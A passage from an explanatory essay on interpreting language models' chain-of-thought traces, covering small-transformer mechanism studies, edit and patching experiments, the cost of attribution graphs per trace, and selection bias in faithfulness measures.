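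This check works well for a lens, which cannot multiply. It works less well for a verbaliser, because a verbaliser given the altered question can calculate the 40 from the text. A better test would keep the visible text the same and swap the hidden states. If the verbaliser receives the Whitfield application with hidden states from a Yusuf run, its description should match the hidden states.

Researchers can also plant a computation and see whether the description mentions it. In another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, hidden instructions told models to reply "N/A" instead of giving a product if it met some condition, such as being odd. Filler text helped with some of these conditions. A verbaliser that received the hidden states from the filler, but not the instructions, should report that the model was checking whether a number is odd. If it described only a multiplication, we would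 know it had missed the check.

A description can pass all these checks and still concern information that the model doesn't use. To rule this out, researchers have to change the hidden state and measure a carefully chosen effect on the model's output. The Jacobian lens defines the direction for "California" as whatever makes the model output "California", so adding that direction and getting "California" only confirms the definition. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features, the model output "Sacramento". This is better evidence, because the California features need not promote that word directly.

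## Joining the partial explanations into an account of a whole trace

A verified description of one hidden state covers only one point in a trace that may run to thousands of tokens. In principle, researchers could join these descriptions through the written text, because P(C | Q) is a product with one factor for each step. Explaining every factor would explain the whole chain, apart from the random draws. Researchers have come close to this for some very small networks.

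### Networks that repeat one operation

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on tasks that repeat a single operation. In one of these tasks, the network reads a row of 0s and 1s and then writes a running record of whether the number of 1s so far is even (0) or odd (1). If x_t is digit number t and s_t is entry number t in the record, then

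s_t = F(s_(t−1), x_t)

where F adds the two numbers and turns a 2 into a 0. For the input 1 0 1 1, the chain is 1 1 0 1, and its last entry is the answer.

The researchers first designed an algorithm for this on paper. When the network is about to write the third entry, the four digits are at positions 1 to 4, a marker for the end of the input is at position 5, and the first two entries are at positions 6 and 7.

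1. The first layer's attention finds the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first layer's MLP combines this with the current position, 7, to work out which digit comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second layer's attention fetches the third digit, which is 1.
4. The second layer's MLP adds this digit to the latest entry, also 1, and gets 0.

The attention patterns in the trained networks matched this design and hardly varied with the digits. Accuracy stayed perfect when Cabannes and colleagues forced the attention to follow the ideal pattern exactly, and fell to near chance when they blocked either of the two lookups. To test the last step, they retrained just the second MLP of a network that had learned only to copy its input, this time on the even-or-odd task. The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The two tasks differ only in F, so this is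 good evidence that the second MLP computes F and the rest of the network fetches F's inputs.

Other networks solved the same tasks differently. Some with small hidden states attended only to every second digit and recovered the other digits from copies made in the first layer. A one-layer network learned to write correct chains for the even-or-odd task without the second layer used for the lookup in step 3. A correct chain therefore isn't enough to identify the algorithm that produced it.

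Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a larger network modelled on GPT-2 in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. A finite state automaton is a system with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Their tasks had 60 states and 60 inputs. In the simplest task, the network keeps a running total that wraps around to 0 after 59, so an input of 20 changes the state from 50 to 10.

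Using activation patching, they found that two places did most of the work at every step: the first MLP at the current input, and the MLPs of the last few layers at the latest written state. Of the 3,600 combinations of state and input, 60 lead to any given next state. The researchers could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP to a particular next state, and 15.5% of its neurons matched the right 60 combinations perfectly. They also compared the neurons that were active for two different prompts:

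overlap = neurons active for both / neurons active for either

The overlap was close to 1 when the prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different ones, as expected if the network represents the state and not how the prompt reached it.

Zhang and colleagues then put wrong states into the written chain. Errors in earlier states made almost no difference, but an error in the latest state reduced accuracy to 0.017. An automaton that reads its latest written state should fail here, because in these tasks the same input never takes two different states to the same next state. Guessing among 60 states would also score 0.017, however, so the figure alone is not conclusive. After training on chains with such errors, the network scored 0.896, so it had found another way to recover the correct state.

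The automaton also fails on longer sequences, which its description doesn't predict. A true automaton would keep working at any length, but networks trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 52.7% at length 23 and none at length 30.

These explanations cover almost the whole generating process, partly because the tasks leave so little to explain. Each point in the trace has only one correct next token, so there is no choice between kinds of step and sampling hardly matters. The researchers also created all the training data. Work on more realistic models has relied on similar regularity. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with DeepSeek-R1's recipe on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. To study how the model checks its answers, the paper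 used mode collapse, the tendency of such training to make a model's outputs very similar.

### Six ways of solving one puzzle

The 2026 ICML paper *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* applies several of these methods to full-sized reasoning models. It examines gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With high reasoning effort, both models solved about 95% of the problems.

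The puzzle's rules are as strict as those of an automaton, but the models could approach it in different ways. The researchers identified six dominant reasoning patterns, including analogy, systematic search and planning a strategy much as a person would. They focused on the strategic passages and found that the model's checks on its own work strongly affected how these passages turned out. When they corrected a mistaken check in some traces and corrupted a correct one in others, the accuracy of the final solution changed, which shows that the checks influenced the solution.

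They then looked for the parts of the network that cause the checks. In these models, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. A small set of experts strongly affected checking, and adding their combined output could make the models check their work.

These two results connect a component of the network to a kind of step, and that kind of step to the final answer. But together they explain how the component affects the answer only if both concern the same property of the step. If the experts determine whether the model writes a check, while the edits changed whether the check reached the right verdict, then we would know what makes the model check and why a correct check matters, but not what makes a check correct. Inducing checks by adding the experts' output doesn't show what normally activates those experts, and the steering vectors for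 backtracking have the same limitation. A full account would also need to explain why a model starts with an analogy on one problem and a systematic search on another.

### What it would cost to cover every step

Even if every method worked perfectly, applying them to a whole trace would take a lot of computing. Suppose a trace has 300 steps and 5,000 tokens. Resampling each step 50 times, as Du and colleagues did, takes

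300 × 50 = 15,000 continuations

On average, a continuation starts halfway through the trace and is about 2,500 tokens long, so the continuations for one trace total roughly 37.5 million tokens. Detecting changes of 0.1 in the answer's probability would take about 117,600 continuations.

Attribution graphs are more expensive. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built them for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that accepts images as well as text. One graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. At that rate, a graph for every token would take

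5,000 × 20 minutes ≈ 1,700 GPU-hours

or about ten weeks on one processor. This is only a rough guide to the cost for text. Each image added 256 tokens to the prompt, which a text-only graph would avoid, but graphs for tokens late in a long trace would have far more earlier text to cover.

The features then need labels. Yang and colleagues used another 20 GPU-hours to find out what activated the roughly 1,000 features in one graph. If no two graphs shared features, 5,000 graphs would take 100,000 GPU-hours. Features recur, so the true figure would be much lower, but people would still have to interpret the graphs. Yang and colleagues had experts group the features by hand, which they considered more accurate than automatic methods. If an expert needed an hour per graph, one trace would take about two and a half years of full-time work.

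A large AI company could afford the computing, and researchers can reduce the amount needed. Making one graph per step instead of one per token would take 100 GPU-hours, provided they could tell which token in each step mattered. They could also resample only every 25 steps at first, which takes 650 continuations, and then repeatedly halve any stretch where the answer's probability has changed. Finding each step responsible for a change would take about 250 more. If six of the 300 steps caused large changes, the total would be about 2,150 continuations, a seventh of the original number. But this procedure would miss two changes that cancelled out within a stretch, and it would work poorly for gradual influences, such as the professor's hint that Macar and colleagues traced. The human labour is harder to reduce, unless automatic labels become good enough to use without checking.

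### One wrong explanation in a hundred

Suppose researchers had an explanation for each step and 99% of these explanations were right. If errors were independent, the chance that all 300 were right would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

For a 95% chance of getting the whole trace right, each explanation would need to be right about 99.98% of the time. Current methods fall far short of this, since attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts.

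The errors are probably not independent, though. An explanation may misread a habit, for example by treating a habitual "Wait" as the detection of a mistake, and the account would then be wrong at many points in some traces and at none in others. If the account were wrong about 10% of the steps in one trace out of ten and right about every step in the rest, it would still be right about 99% of steps on average, but it would be completely correct for nine traces in ten. A mislabelled feature would have a similar effect, because the mistake would recur wherever the feature was active.

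Most steps also matter little to the answer. If 2% of steps are consequential, as Du and colleagues found in one small model, a trace of 300 steps would have six consequential ones. With 99% accuracy per step and independent errors, the chance of explaining all six correctly is 0.99⁶, or about 94%. This assumes that consequential steps are as easy to explain as the others. They may well be the hardest, because routine steps such as copying a number or finishing a sum are easier to trace than a sudden suspicion about point A. An account could be wrong about three of the six, right about everything else, and still score 99%, so any accuracy figure for a whole-trace account should report the consequential steps separately.

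### When a test changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, raise a different problem: the experiments that measure what a step does may change what it does. They gave gpt-oss-20b 256 additions of two three-digit numbers, with every chain in the same format. For 111 + 435, the working was:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The researchers changed a number in one step and looked at what the model wrote next. If the second 511 becomes 611, a model that relies on that number should write 641, and one that gets the result from elsewhere should write 541. The model followed the change in 21.1% of cases for this step, and in 39.3% on average across the steps they tested.

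Two people classified 60 of the continuations that the model wrote freely after a change. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 10.0%, it added a step that made the error harmless, such as turning a mistaken 500 into "500 − 325". In the remaining 13.3%, it worked with the error but still gave the right answer. A standard mistake test measures only whether the final answer changes, so it would give the same result for an open correction as for an answer that ignored the written steps.

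Kang and colleagues took the frequent corrections as a sign that the model might rely on the number in normal use but stop once the number looks wrong. In the first of two tests, they left the text unchanged and replaced the hidden state at the number, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the replacement when it was made in the middle layers, from about 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when it was made in earlier or later layers. This fits the idea that the early layers compare the number with the rest of the text, and that a replacement made after those layers is not checked.

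Second, they froze the model's attention. They recorded attention patterns on 20 other additions, some with an altered number and some without, and imposed these patterns on the altered chains. The table shows how often the model then followed the altered number.

| Attention while reading the altered chain | Followed the change |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from other altered chains | 14.7% |
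| Copied from unaltered chains | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control showing that freezing attention does not by itself make the model follow the change. The increase in the last row therefore comes from using the attention of a normal run. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model normally depends on this number much more than an ordinary edit suggests.

One reply is that the mechanism never changed and the original description was too simple. The chain contains 511 twice, and the edit made the two copies disagree. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies to 611, the model followed the change every time, even though 111 + 400 = 611 is false. A single rule could cover both results, in which the model uses the number if the copies agree and otherwise looks for another source. On this view, the edit revealed a backup that had always been there. Researchers could describe the whole rule,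 but they would need to test many combinations of edits to find it, and a long trace repeats far more information than three additions do.

The freezing may also have distorted the results. Forcing a network to use attention from another problem is itself a large disturbance, and it worked better at some steps than others. At the first addition, the model often produced numbers that were neither the original result nor the altered one. When the model had to state the sum, it followed the change less often with either frozen pattern than with free attention. Kang and colleagues suggest that freezing damages the computation generally. The 73.3% is therefore more useful as evidence that attention matters at this step than as an estimate of how much the model normally relies on the number.

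They also subtracted a steering vector for backtracking, which they interpret as a direction for doubt. The model then followed the change 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%, while random vectors had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between altered and unaltered hidden states was small and did not point in the backtracking vector's direction, so they consider the result inconclusive.

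Another reply is that the task was too easy. The model can add three-digit numbers without writing anything, so it always has another way to get the answer, which it might lack on a hard problem. Kang and colleagues accept that chains probably matter more on harder tasks, but note that the individual steps of a hard problem are often easy. The results also depended on the model and the prompt. At most steps, a small distilled DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-20b under two other prompts followed the change either nearly always or almost never.

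The experiment shows that two methods can disagree about a step even when both are right. A mistake test lets attention adjust to the edited text, while an attribution graph keeps attention fixed as it was in the original run. If researchers took a step's importance from a mistake test and its mechanism from a graph, they would be combining results from the network under two different conditions. They could reduce this problem by collecting traces in which the model made its own mistake and checking whether later steps followed from it. This requires no edit, but such mistakes are rare on easy problems, and the problems that produce them may be unusual in other ways.

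### Leaving out the wrong answers

Partial explanations may also come from different sets of traces. Many experiments use only questions that the model answered correctly, since it is then easy to see when an intervention causes a mistake. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculate how this affects a common measure, the share of cases in which the answer changes as it should after an edit. The share among correctly answered questions exceeds the share among all questions by

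gap = Cov(follows, correct) / P(correct)

The covariance is the probability that a case both follows the edit and had a correct answer, minus the product of the two separate probabilities. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and follows the edit on 60 of those, but on only 5 of the other 20. It then follows the edit in 75% of the cases with correct answers and 65% of all cases, a difference of 10 percentage points. Dividing the covariance by the probability of a correct answer gives the same difference: (0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80) / 0.80 = 0.10.

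In experiments on arithmetic problems, a program calculated what each answer should become after an edit. For GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, keeping only correct answers raised the share by 7.4 percentage points, and it also rose in the three other setups. One likely reason is difficulty, since a model may be both less accurate and less consistent on harder problems. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the increase for GLM-5.3, and Pan and Pan don't explain the rest.

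A gap of 7.4 points is modest, but Du and colleagues compared the consequential steps behind right and wrong answers and found that wrong answers can also arise differently. An account based only on successful traces would miss this difference. Jia and Mu's mistake tests and Han and colleagues' puzzle experiments both left out wrong answers, so their results may not describe how the same models fail. Pan and Pan recommend using all traces whenever researchers can determine what the edited answer should be. When researchers can't, as with most questions in ordinary language, Pan and Pan want them to state which traces they kept.

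### Predicting many traces instead of explaining one

Researchers could already test a less detailed account that predicts which kinds of trace a model will write and how often, and they have some of the necessary measurements. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) sorts 1,000 traces from seven reasoning models into five patterns and finds that one of them, reflecting and verifying, dominates in most of the models, especially on science questions. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) counts individual steps and finds that those proposing something made up 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. Qwen3-8B was more likely to follow one proposal with another after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss-120b's. This connects a regularity in the traces to its source in the training data without explaining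 the network's internal computation.

The simplest predictive model would calculate the probability of each kind of next step from the current kind alone. Suppose a proposal follows a proposal 40% of the time. If nothing else matters, the three steps after a proposal will all be proposals in 0.4³, or 6.4%, of cases. If the real figure were 15%, earlier steps would matter too, perhaps because a few failed ideas make another proposal more likely. Researchers could add that effect to the account and test it again on new questions.

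To pass a fair test, the account should predict traces better than someone who expects reflection and verification in every trace, and better than a capable observer who has seen one earlier response. It should also predict the effect of changes, such as a different surname on a loan application. The test should include traces with wrong answers.

The account could also predict when answers form. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts traces at fixed percentages of their length and reads each answer option's probability directly from the model's next-token probabilities. With ten cuts, this method takes ten short runs per trace instead of thousands of continuations, but it has the same weakness as other forced answers.

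Such a test takes a manageable amount of compute. The 37.5 million tokens needed to resample every step of one trace would be enough to generate about 7,500 complete traces, or 100 for each of 75 questions. With 100 traces, an estimated frequency near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Whitfield and Yusuf.

Even a very accurate forecast would not establish which method the network uses, as the even-or-odd networks show. Researchers would still have to look inside the network to find out, but the forecast could help them choose where to look by identifying the points where a model's traces diverge.
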